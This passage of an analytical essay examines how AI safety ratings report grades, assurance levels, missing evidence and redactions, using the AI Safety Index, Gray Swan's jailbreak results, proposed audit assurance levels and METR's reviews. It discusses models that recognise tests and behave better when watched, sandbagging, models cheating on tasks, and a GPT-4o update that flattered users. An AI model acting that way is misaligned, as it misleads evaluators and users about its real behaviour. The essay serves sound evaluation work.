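| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Under the other rule, six of the nine grades and two of the main findings would change. The institute reported that no company scored above a C+, but Anthropic would get a B-. It also cited three failing companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe, as evidence that inadequate safety is a global problem. Only Mistral would fail under the other rule, and a journalist might have described the problem as European.

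A very small change in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 the following July. That drop of 0.03 lowered its grade from C+ to C, which the July scorecard marks with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C and the scorecard shows no arrow. The full July report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, giving a C in the table and a C+ in the paragraph above it.

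A single reviewer could have raised OpenAI's overall grade to a C+. If all seven reviewers had graded a particular domain and one had given OpenAI a full letter more there, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, roughly the amount it needed (author's calculation). If fewer reviewers had graded the domain, a smaller change in one reviewer's grade would have been enough. The institute would do better to reserve the arrows for changes too large for one reviewer to cause.

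Rounding down is a sensible rule for safety, because a C+ then means a score of at least 2.3. But the institute should state the rule, because readers who know only the grade values would probably expect 2.66 to be a B-.

An evaluator can publish percentages instead of rounding scores into letters. SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators the institute uses for its Safety Frameworks domain, does this when it rates companies' written plans for managing severe risks. Percentages preserve small differences, but they have the same problem with weights. Readers can also easily mistake a plan's score of 35% against a list of good practices for a measure of how safe the company is.

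### How the press reported the grades

The institute's two-page summary prints all 54 domain grades directly below the overall ones, so journalists had both, but most used only the overall result. In a Korean daily, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) listed the six domains but gave only overall letter grades. Axios did the same, although it named Existential Safety as the weakest category. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a French news agency report, gave ranks but no letter grades. The Straits Times mentioned that no company had earned an A in any category, but it swapped two ranks, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

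Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, went further and turned first place into a claim about safety, calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. Those experts had given Anthropic a C+ for its practices and judged that no company in the industry had a credible plan for controlling the systems it was building.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was the most useful of these six articles for a buyer. It was the only one to print a company's grade in a particular domain, and it warned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models behave in use. It advised procurement teams to ask suppliers for current test results and incident procedures. But its headline, too, was about the overall grade.

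Six articles are a small sample, and a striking domain result can still reach the public. Fortune (2025) singled out Existential Safety in its coverage of the December edition. Every company had a D or an F in that domain, which made the result easy to report. A mixed profile, such as Meta's D- for Current Harms and C- for its safety framework, is harder to fit into a headline. An evaluator who wants the public to notice a particular weakness therefore can't rely on printing it under the overall grade.

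The attention an overall grade attracts may also put pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute gives this as one of the index's purposes. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had answered it, compared with very little interest at first. But the share that answered fell from five of eight in December to five of nine in July. Anthropic, the leading company, scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 overall in three editions. These scores show little sign so far that the grade has changed what the company does.

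### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in its first appearance in the index, rejected the method. The French company releases its models' weights (their parameters), so customers can run and modify the models. It told Axios that the index penalises this openness, because business customers decide how to adapt the models and can add the safety controls they need. According to Boursorama, Mistral also argued that the institute had designed its criteria for closed models. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral, unlike most of the other companies, had chosen not to answer the survey.

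His reply helps explain why the reviewers had little evidence about Mistral, but it doesn't address the complaint about the criteria. On that point the index is more balanced than Mistral suggests. Released weights count as a weakness in one Current Harms indicator, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and as a strength in another, because customers can run the model without sending their data to the developer.

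Mistral has a stronger case on the benchmarks in that domain. Its model had the worst average on the Center for AI Safety's tests, but those tests leave out the controls that a careful customer would add. A bank that adds its own filters may end up with a safer product than the score indicates. Other customers will add no controls, or will remove existing safeguards, so the score for the model alone is still useful.

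The domain grades show that Mistral's last place owes more to missing policies and disclosures than to its open models, which nobody could have worked out from the F alone. If the institute dropped Current Harms, Mistral would still have four Fs and a D-, the same letters as DeepSeek and worse than those of the other seven companies. Mistral has published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy, and releasing weights does not prevent a company from publishing either. The rest of the ranking doesn't follow a simple split between open and closed models. Tegmark and the institute's researcher Sabina Nong both cautioned Krishan against that reading, because xAI, which keeps its leading models closed, scored close to DeepSeek. Z.ai, which releases the weights of its leading model, ranked above xAI.

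### Publishing each result separately

The home page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by contrast, gives results one benchmark at a time, with no overall score. In early December 2026 the tracker covered 17 benchmarks and had a separate report for each of 78 models. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the home page lists failure rates of 1.4% for chemical weapons, 2.9% for biological weapons and, as mentioned earlier, 0.8% for cheating. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the corresponding rates are 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%.

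Averaging these figures would make little sense. Astra's mean of 1.7% combines the two weapons figures, which give the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards in one attempt, with the cheating figure, which gives the share of ordinary tasks on which the model cheated. Astra's report also has 16 results, while GPT-6.2 Sol's has nine and Gemini 4 Neon's has eight, so overall averages would compare different sets of tests, as happened with Alibaba.

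Separate results are more informative, but they take more effort to read. A parent is unlikely to work through 16 percentages, and a developer can quote whichever one looks best. Journalists will also supply a summary if the evaluator doesn't. The headline of Whitehead's article on the tracker was that open models fared worst. That summary is much cruder than a table of failure rates, and it doesn't help a buyer choose between two open models.

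Even a single failure rate can mislead, because it depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If a model has a failure rate of *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the two models' results for chemical weapons (author's calculations).

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
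| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 19% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 59% | 99.7% |

Astra sounds close to safe at 1.4% but not at 19%. The comparison between the models also depends on the number of attempts. Neon is four times as likely as Astra to fail in one attempt, three times as likely over 15, and only 1.3 times as likely over 100. The first column is more relevant to a buyer worried about casual misuse, and it shows a large difference. A government worried about a determined attacker would learn more from the last column, where the two models look much alike.

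Results from tests that allow different numbers of attempts can appear side by side. GPT-6.2 Sol's failure rate for chemical weapons is 2.3% in one attempt, while Gemini 4 Argon's rate for hidden malicious instructions is 2.3% within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, Sol's rate would be about 29% over 15 attempts (author's calculation). The two tests also measure different things, but a reader who saw both numbers in one list would naturally take them as equivalent.

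Real attempts are not independent, so the figures for 15 and 100 attempts are only illustrations. If a model fails 14% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest, its average failure rate is still 1.4%. But an attacker who repeats a randomly chosen request 15 times would succeed about 9% of the time, compared with 19% if attempts were independent (author's calculation). An attacker who learns from each refusal would succeed more often than one who repeats the same request.

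In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, about 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. If every message had the same independent chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded, but only 26% of the participants ever did. Some people probably sent very few messages, which would explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that success depends heavily on the attacker's skill and choice of target. An evaluator should therefore state who the attackers were and how many attempts they were allowed for each failure rate, and use the same number of attempts for every figure in a list.

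### Letting a weak area cap the grade

An evaluator can give a single overall grade without letting strengths cancel out weaknesses by setting a minimum score for each part of the assessment. Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for new cars in Europe, has assessed cars in four stages since 2026: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car needs a minimum percentage in every stage to earn a given number of stars, so its weakest stage limits its rating.

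Euro NCAP applied the same principle to its older categories. In 2021 the Dacia Jogger scored 70% for protecting adults in a crash but only 39% for safety technology, such as seat-belt reminders and automatic braking, and received one star. The rating was controversial among drivers who cared mainly about surviving a crash, but critics could see the reason for it because Euro NCAP publishes the percentages next to the stars.

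The effect of such a rule on the AI Safety Index would depend on how strict it was. If no company could receive an overall grade above its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F, because all six failed Existential Safety. Meta, which scored 1.32, would then get the same grade as Mistral, which scored 0.33. If the overall grade could be up to one full letter above the lowest domain grade, only Meta's grade would change in this edition, from D+ to D (author's calculations).

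Caps also make the overall grade more sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose that a company deserves a score of 2.0 in each of six areas, and that each measured score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean of the six scores will usually be close to 2.0, but the lowest will be about 1.6 on average. With 17 areas, the lowest will be about 1.5 (author's calculations, assuming normally distributed errors). A company would then lose marks because the evaluator had tested it in more areas. Evaluators can reduce this problem by capping the grade only when the evidence clearly shows that a company is below the minimum in an area.

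A cap on the overall grade makes most sense for hazards so serious that good results elsewhere could not compensate for them. Help with building weapons is a clear candidate for a general chatbot, as is encouragement of self-harm for a product that children use. Existential Safety is a poor choice for a school picking a homework tutor, since it would push almost every supplier to the bottom without giving the school any information about the tutor. It is a much better choice for a regulator that oversees the companies building the most capable systems.

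The main advantage of a cap is its effect on incentives. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-. Without a cap, it could close that gap by improving less than one step in any single domain, including Information Sharing. Under the looser cap, it would also have to raise Existential Safety from D+ to C-.

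## Showing how strong the evidence is

Two chatbots can earn the same good grade after very different amounts of scrutiny. An evaluator might spend three weeks sending prompts to one, and six months reading internal safety documents and interviewing staff for the other. If the evaluator finds no serious problem in either, the finding is the same for both, but the one from the six-month evaluation deserves more trust. The evaluator can show this difference by printing an assurance level next to each finding to indicate how deeply they could check.

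An evaluator could instead build the strength of the evidence into the grade by marking down any system it could not examine properly. The AI Safety Index does something like this, since Mistral's F partly reflects how little the company had published. That makes sense for an index that grades disclosure, but in a product rating it would mislead buyers, because a D could mean either that the evaluator found dangerous behaviour or that it could barely test the system. A buyer should avoid the first product, but the second may only need more testing.

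Lowering grades by a fixed amount when evidence is limited would also treat good and bad findings the same way. A single documented failure can justify a bad grade even after a short test, but whether a good grade is justified depends on how thoroughly the evaluator looked for failures.

Judging the evidence separately also lets an evaluator criticise an argument without contradicting its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey Anthropic had cited. A weakly supported conclusion can still be true, so anyone who took the review as proof of high risk would have misread it.

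### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. The levels differ in how long the auditors work, what they can see, how much of the company they examine and how much they have to trust it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Assumptions about deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
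| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | One system and the decisions about it | Auditors take the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to a model's inner workings, samples of training logs, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | The company is not actively deceiving the auditors, and the areas they sample are typical |
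| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety | Everything the company does | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, tests of computer hardware, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Everything, including the hardware | The company may be using large resources to cheat |

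At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. AAL-2 can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results but would probably miss a sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 would catch most concealment, although Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for uses such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

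The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. It doesn't yet recommend the top two levels for any company because the methods aren't ready, and it calls for research and pilot projects instead. Its cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The scheme isn't meant for a small firm that builds a homework app on another company's model.

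A separate name for shallow evaluations is useful because outsiders tend to overestimate them. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude audits. It had lacked the necessary access, and confidentiality agreements covered everything it found. Later evaluations have still relied partly on what developers say. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. Such answers are evidence, but readers should know that they came from the company under review.

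### Why a high level can look like a safety grade

An audit could have a very high assurance level and a very bad finding, for example if an auditor with years of unrestricted access established beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards were terrible. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, but most of their examples are favourable because they expect companies to work closely with auditors and fix problems before publication.

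If they are right, most published high-level audits will contain good news, and readers will learn to treat a high level as a good sign. It will be one to some extent, because a company that lets auditors monitor it continuously is less likely to hide a problem for long, and a company with something to hide is less likely to invite them in. But buyers most need to distinguish an audit's level from its findings in the exceptional case, when a thorough audit has found something bad.

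The name adds to the risk of misreading, because "assurance" is close to "reassurance" in ordinary English and a scale that rises from 1 to 4 looks like a star rating. A developer could truthfully advertise an "AAL-3 audited" model without mentioning what the auditors concluded.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has used seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, since 1999. The levels indicate how rigorously evaluators tested a product, not how secure it is. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* explains that every product at a given level must meet the same assurance requirements, but the security functions tested differ and appear in a separate document. Two products can therefore both carry EAL4 even though evaluators tested them for protection against different things.

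Sellers have not always explained this to buyers. GovLoop's *Common Criteria what some vendors don't tell you* notes that product literature often displays the number but leaves out the properties that evaluators tested. KVM Switches Online's *Secure EAL4+ Secure KVM Switches*, a retailer's page for switches that let a person control several computers from one keyboard, defines the level as "a security rank". A buyer of such a switch would want to know whether data can leak from one computer to another, but can't learn that from the number. Even a reference work, ITWissen.info's *evaluation assurance level (EAL)*, says that higher numbers represent "a higher security standard". These few examples don't show how common the mistake is. But if people who write about security products for a living can make it, parents choosing a chatbot probably will too.

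A level can also mislead people about how thorough the testing was. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), the security specialist Alan Paller complained that evaluations at the lower levels, which most products received, were "testing the paperwork", because evaluators had to examine the development process and its documents but not the software itself. He overstated the point, since ITWissen.info describes functional tests even at EAL1, but customers who thought experts had searched the code for flaws would still have been wrong. Buyers could misunderstand AAL-1 audits in the same way if the legend doesn't explain what the auditors did.

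Evaluators can make the mistake less likely by printing the finding first, in larger type, and stating the evidence level in words, such as "How thoroughly checked: moderate (2 of 4)". They could also forbid developers from quoting the level without the finding, much as MLCommons requires anyone who publishes a result to give the version number.

### What financial auditors' opinions offer

Auditors use different terms for a bad result and a lack of evidence. An unqualified opinion means that a company's accounts are fair in all material respects, where "material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular matter. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are unfair. Auditors issue a disclaimer of opinion when they cannot get enough evidence to judge the accounts.

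All four belong to full audits, which give what accountants call "reasonable assurance". A cheaper, narrower engagement gives only "limited assurance", and the auditor words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to its attention that would suggest a material misstatement (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, *Managing Expectations*, 2025). The table applies each form to an invented claim that a chatbot's safeguards for teenagers meet a published standard.

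| Form | Statement about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Unqualified opinion | The safeguards meet the standard in all important respects. |
| Qualified opinion, known fault | The safeguards meet the standard, except that they fail in voice conversations. |
| Qualified opinion, missing evidence | The safeguards meet the standard, except that the evaluator could not test voice conversations. |
| Adverse opinion | The safeguards do not meet the standard, and they fail in most kinds of conversation. |
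| Disclaimer of opinion | The evaluator could not test enough to reach a conclusion. |
| Limited assurance | In three weeks of testing, nothing came to the evaluator's attention to suggest that the safeguards fall short of the standard. |

A qualified opinion can result from either a known fault or missing evidence. Accountants write "except for the effects of" the matter when the fault is known, and "except for the possible effects of" the matter when evidence is missing. Specialists may notice the word "possible", but few parents would, so an AI rating should spell out the difference, as the two rows of the table do.

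For a rating, an opinion on whether a developer's practices meet an outside standard is more useful than an opinion on whether its claims are accurate, because a developer can always make a modest claim and keep to it. In financial auditing, an unqualified opinion means that a company described its finances fairly, and a company on the edge of bankruptcy can receive one if it reports its losses honestly. Similarly, an evaluator could give an unqualified opinion on a developer's claim that its model resists 60% of attacks, and the model would still be easy to misuse. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify companies' claims and to judge their practices against outside standards.

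### Whether readers notice the difference

Researchers have tested accountants' wording on readers, mostly with reports on companies' environmental and social performance. Bhaskar and colleagues compared MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, with auditors who had an average of 8.7 years of experience. Everyone read the same disclosure about a company's water management, with either limited or reasonable assurance, and said how confident they were in it.

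The students were less confident in the disclosure when it had limited rather than reasonable assurance, but they were still more confident in it than the auditors were. With reasonable assurance, the gap between the two groups disappeared. The students understood that limited assurance is weaker, but not how much weaker. This is worrying for AI ratings because AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, is a form of limited assurance.

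An earlier experiment, *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012), suggests a remedy. Low and Boo varied whether reports included a passage comparing the evidence and assurance of limited-assurance and reasonable-assurance engagements. Without the passage, readers could not tell the two levels apart. Accounting rules at the time required it only in limited-assurance reports, and when it appeared only there, only readers who knew more about auditing could tell the difference. When both kinds of report included it, less informed readers could as well.

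Some readers mistake weaker assurance for stronger assurance. *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* found that participants thought a limited-assurance report conveyed more assurance than a reasonable-assurance one. Participants also found a report harder to understand when it combined assurance on sustainability with assurance on the financial accounts. The assurance level affected their investment judgments only when the sustainability assurance was reported separately.

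The students in the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues got the order right, so differences in wording or layout may explain the reversal. The accountants' terms don't help, because "reasonable" sounds modest and doesn't suggest a higher level than "limited". Limited, moderate, high and very high are better names because their order is clear.

None of these experiments involved AI or parents, and people may read a product label less carefully than an investor reads a report. The experiments still support putting a comparison in every rating, including the best ones. Next to "limited", for example, an evaluator could add one line to tell readers what it did not do: "A moderate check would also include internal documents and staff interviews."

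### Separate marks for missing results

A rating that covers many hazards will usually have gaps. If the evaluator leaves them blank, readers have to guess why, and an average may hide the gap, as it did with Alibaba's missing benchmark result. Brundage and colleagues say an audit report should list what the auditors excluded and why, whether because they lacked resources, the risk did not apply or the company refused access. A short rating should use marks to give the same information.

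"Not tested" means the evaluator did not attempt a test, perhaps because it had no expert on biological weapons or its budget ran out. Another evaluator could run the missing test, and a buyer who cares about that hazard could commission one.

"Tested without result" means that the evaluator tested the system but learned too little to reach a conclusion. The automated judge may have made too many errors, or the developer may have replaced the model halfway through. Repeating the same test might not help. This mark must also look different from "no failures found", because a hurried reader could easily think "without result" means the evaluator found nothing wrong. "Inconclusive" would be a safer label for the public.

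"Evidence withheld" means the information exists but the developer chose not to share it. A buyer can ask the developer why, and a regulator may be able to demand the information.

If withholding evidence had no consequences, developers would withhold it whenever it looked bad. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite auditing standards as precedents. Those standards are milder than the phrase suggests, because a financial auditor who is refused evidence gives a qualified opinion, declines to give an opinion, or resigns. To give an adverse opinion, the auditor needs evidence of misstatement.

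The accountants' approach would work well for AI ratings too. When a developer withholds information, the evaluator should refuse a good grade in that area and name the developer as the reason, but it shouldn't report a failure it never observed. Buyers can draw their own negative conclusions from the grade, and a developer with a legitimate reason for secrecy isn't falsely accused.

The hardest gap for readers to spot is a company that has withdrawn from an assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission. METR allowed participants to withdraw silently before they had approved any of their non-public information for the report, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. METR disclosed this rule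 and said it relies on good working relationships with developers. A rating scheme should publish the list of participants before testing starts and mark any that leave as "withdrawn".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

It matters whether evidence is withheld from the evaluator or only from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, involved both. It studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and was not a safety rating, but METR had to present conclusions without showing most of the evidence for them.

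METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and data on computing power, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

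In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive. The interviews also excluded some sensitive topics. These gaps weaken the finding because METR had less evidence to base it on.

Anthropic then used its right to redact METR's full report of about 100 pages, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the company wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions stopped everyone else from checking METR's judgment, though they did not make it less well founded. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

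Publishing the redacted evidence would not have removed the uncertainty. METR also disclosed that much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. An evaluator can have excellent access and still be uncertain, so an assurance level cannot replace a range such as 1.3 to 3.

One of METR's conclusions has the same form as limited assurance. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. Finding nothing is usually good news in a safety test, but here it was bad news for anyone who hoped that progress would slow down by itself. An evaluator who uses a mark such as "nothing found" therefore needs to state what they were looking for.

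Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap and make the risks worse. That is a plausible reason to hide technical details, but outsiders can't judge whether it justifies every redaction. They also have some reason for caution, because KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

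METR didn't assign the study a level in the AAL scheme, and it doesn't fit neatly into one. Its 11-week length and use of internal data and interviews resemble AAL-2, but it covered only one question, and METR relied on Anthropic's staff to collect much of the data, which is closer to AAL-1 (author's judgment). Many evaluations will be deeper in some respects than in others, so a rating should list the duration, access and scope as well as the level.

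METR also uses a short label for redactions. Its Frontier Risk Report opens with a "redaction summary statement", which says that companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. METR calls the statement "qualified" when important evidence is missing. The assessment of Anthropic opens with a much longer statement describing the heavy redactions. A rating could use a similar label with three levels: nothing important redacted, some important evidence redacted, and most important evidence redacted.

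The label depends on the evaluator's judgment of what is important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that these removals did not trigger a qualified statement. The label would be more reliable if a second organisation could read the full report and confirm it.

Better terms may make some redactions unnecessary. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may still redact material such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. McCandlish said that the November study was separate from this arrangement, so its redactions don't show how the new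 terms will work.

### When a model recognises the test

Even when the developer is honest and the evaluator diligent, a test can mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested, as models increasingly can. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was low but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence of its good behavior. METR was right to separate its judgment of the risk from its doubt about the evidence, because it had reason to be less sure that the model was safe but no evidence that it was dangerous.

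If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its measured failure rate may be too low, and unlike sampling error, this bias doesn't shrink with more prompts. Suppose that a model recognises a share *q* of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. The measured failure rate is then (1 − *q*) times the rate in real use, assuming that the model never mistakes a real user for a tester. If it recognises 80% of the prompts and fails on 0.2% of all prompts, its failure rate in real use is 1%. Running ten times as many prompts would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1%.

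The same applies to a perfect score. By the rule of three, no failures in 1,000 prompts would normally put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 800 of those prompts, only the other 200 are informative, and the limit rises to 1.5% (author's calculations).

In practice the evaluator doesn't know *q*. It can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The bias can also go the other way, since a model that thinks a situation is artificial may behave worse because nothing seems to be at stake.

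A high AI Assurance Level (AAL) doesn't by itself show whether a model recognised that it was being tested. The AALs mainly describe how well auditors could detect deception by the company, and a company may know no more than its auditors about how its model behaves outside tests. Deeper access does help, and at AAL-2 Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to use a model's inner workings to look for "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on a test. But an evaluator could do everything else at that level and learn nothing about test recognition. The rating should therefore have a separate line on whether the evaluator checked for test recognition and what it found. If the model recognised most of the tests for a hazard and behaved well, the evaluator should mark the result for that hazard "inconclusive".

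### Two systems with the same finding

The table shows how a rating could present two invented chatbots that have the same finding but very different evidence.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | No serious weakness found | No serious weakness found |
| **How thoroughly checked** | Limited (1 of 4) | Moderate (2 of 4) |
| Time and access | Three weeks of prompts and a few internal documents | Five months, with internal safety documents and staff interviews |
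| Self-harm | No failures in 300 prompts | No failures in 6,000 prompts |
| Help with cyberattacks | Not tested | No serious failures |
| Voice conversations | Inconclusive | No serious failures |
| Did the model recognise tests? | Not checked | Yes, about one in ten |
| Withheld from the evaluator | Nothing it asked for | Some training data |
| Withheld from the public | Nothing important | Most of the important evidence |

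A school that saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. The row on self-harm shows a large difference. A's failure rate could be as high as 1%, while the upper limit for B is about 0.06%, even after leaving out the tenth of the prompts that the model recognised as tests. A's limit may also be too low, because nobody checked whether the model recognised the tests. If it recognised half of them, the limit would be 2% (author's calculations).

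B's evidence is stronger than A's, but readers can't check most of it, whereas they can see exactly how weak A's is. A parent has no practical way to check either, and would do better to choose B if the evaluator has a good record. A regulator with legal powers could ask for B's redacted evidence before relying on the rating. A company that wants a chatbot with voice functions can't use A's rating until someone repeats the inconclusive test.

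Suppose the evaluator had found that B gives dangerous advice about self-harm. B's assurance level would still be higher than A's, because the evidence for the finding about B would be stronger. A school that picked the chatbot with the higher level would be choosing the one known to give dangerous advice.

Some readers will look only at the finding, whatever else the evaluator prints, so the evaluator can use the assurance level to limit how favourable the finding may be. At AAL-1 the best possible finding could be "no serious weakness found", and a positive statement such as "meets the standard" could require AAL-2. Unfavourable findings could be issued at any level. Under this rule, the two chatbots could not have received the same finding if B had met the standard.

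The obvious objection is cost. If Brundage and colleagues are roughly right about prices, a developer would need about $1 million to qualify for the better wording. That favors large companies, because many small ones cannot afford it. An evaluator could reduce the problem by scaling the requirements to the product. A homework app with one function and no voice mode needs far less examination than a general chatbot, so a thorough check should cost far less.

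## Writing the legend

The legend gives the version of the chatbot that the evaluator tested and whether that version is still on sale. Without these facts, a grade and an assurance level are of little use to a buyer. The legend has to be short enough to read on an app's download page, but if the evaluator leaves something out, readers will guess, and many will guess in the chatbot's favor.

### What the grade covers

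A product name such as "ChatGPT" covers several models and types of account, so it rarely identifies what the evaluator tested. The evaluator should give the version number, the type of account and the settings, and say whether testers used the app or the programming interface that businesses use to connect to the model. A company that chooses its own settings also needs to know which filters were on, because switching one off may invalidate the grade.

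The legend also has to name the languages and the kind of use that the rating covers. AILuminate grades each language separately, so a grade of Very Good in English is not evidence of how safe the system is in French. It also tests only single replies. Safeguards that hold for one reply may fail later in a long conversation, so such a rating should include the words "single replies only".

No evaluator can list every hazard it left out, so the legend should name the ones that buyers would otherwise assume the grade covers. A simple way to find these is to show a draft legend to 20 buyers and ask them which hazards the evaluator tested. The final legend should name every hazard that they wrongly include.

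The legend should also show who paid for the test and whether the developer could edit or block the result. The word "independent" is too vague to convey this. Anthropic helps fund Common Sense Media's testing institute and had the right to redact METR's report. Both evaluators could call themselves independent, but a reader might still want to treat them differently.

The legend has to define the grade. Few people would guess that AILuminate's "Very Good" depends on how other systems performed. One sentence is enough if it gives the grade's boundary and its place on the scale, such as "second of five".

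### When the product changes

A developer can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight without changing the name buyers see. It might replace the model, edit the system prompt, loosen a filter or send more questions to a cheaper model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The new version, still called GPT-4o, flattered users and endorsed some of their bad decisions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. A good grade from the week before would have been misleading for as long as the update lasted.

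The legend needs the date of the test, which may be months before the date of publication. It also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that end the rating early. It needs both because the developer could replace the model the day after the test, and the list works only if the developer reports the changes.

Developers adjust their products so often that a full re-test after every change would be impractical. When a product switches to a new model, its rating should be suspended until the evaluator has tested the new model. The evaluator can cover smaller changes, and any the developer doesn't mention, with regular spot checks using prompts the developer has never seen.

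Suppose a chatbot failed on 0.5% of prompts when the evaluator graded it. Each week the evaluator sends 200 new prompts, and four or more failures raise an alarm. If nothing has changed, a false alarm will occur about once a year. If an update has raised the failure rate to 3%, a single check will catch it about 85% of the time. A rise to 1% would set off the alarm in only about one week in seven (author's calculations). An alarm should lead to a full re-test, because 200 prompts are too few to justify a new grade.

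### Words and numbers

Many legends describe risk with words such as "low" or "unlikely". Some of the best evidence on how people read these words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. The panel gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a chance of more than 90%, and "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 10%.

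In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report containing terms such as "very likely" and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Some participants saw only the terms, some could also consult the panel's definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. Participants read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their readings varied with their views on climate change. With numbers beside the terms, they agreed more with the panel and with each other, whatever their views.

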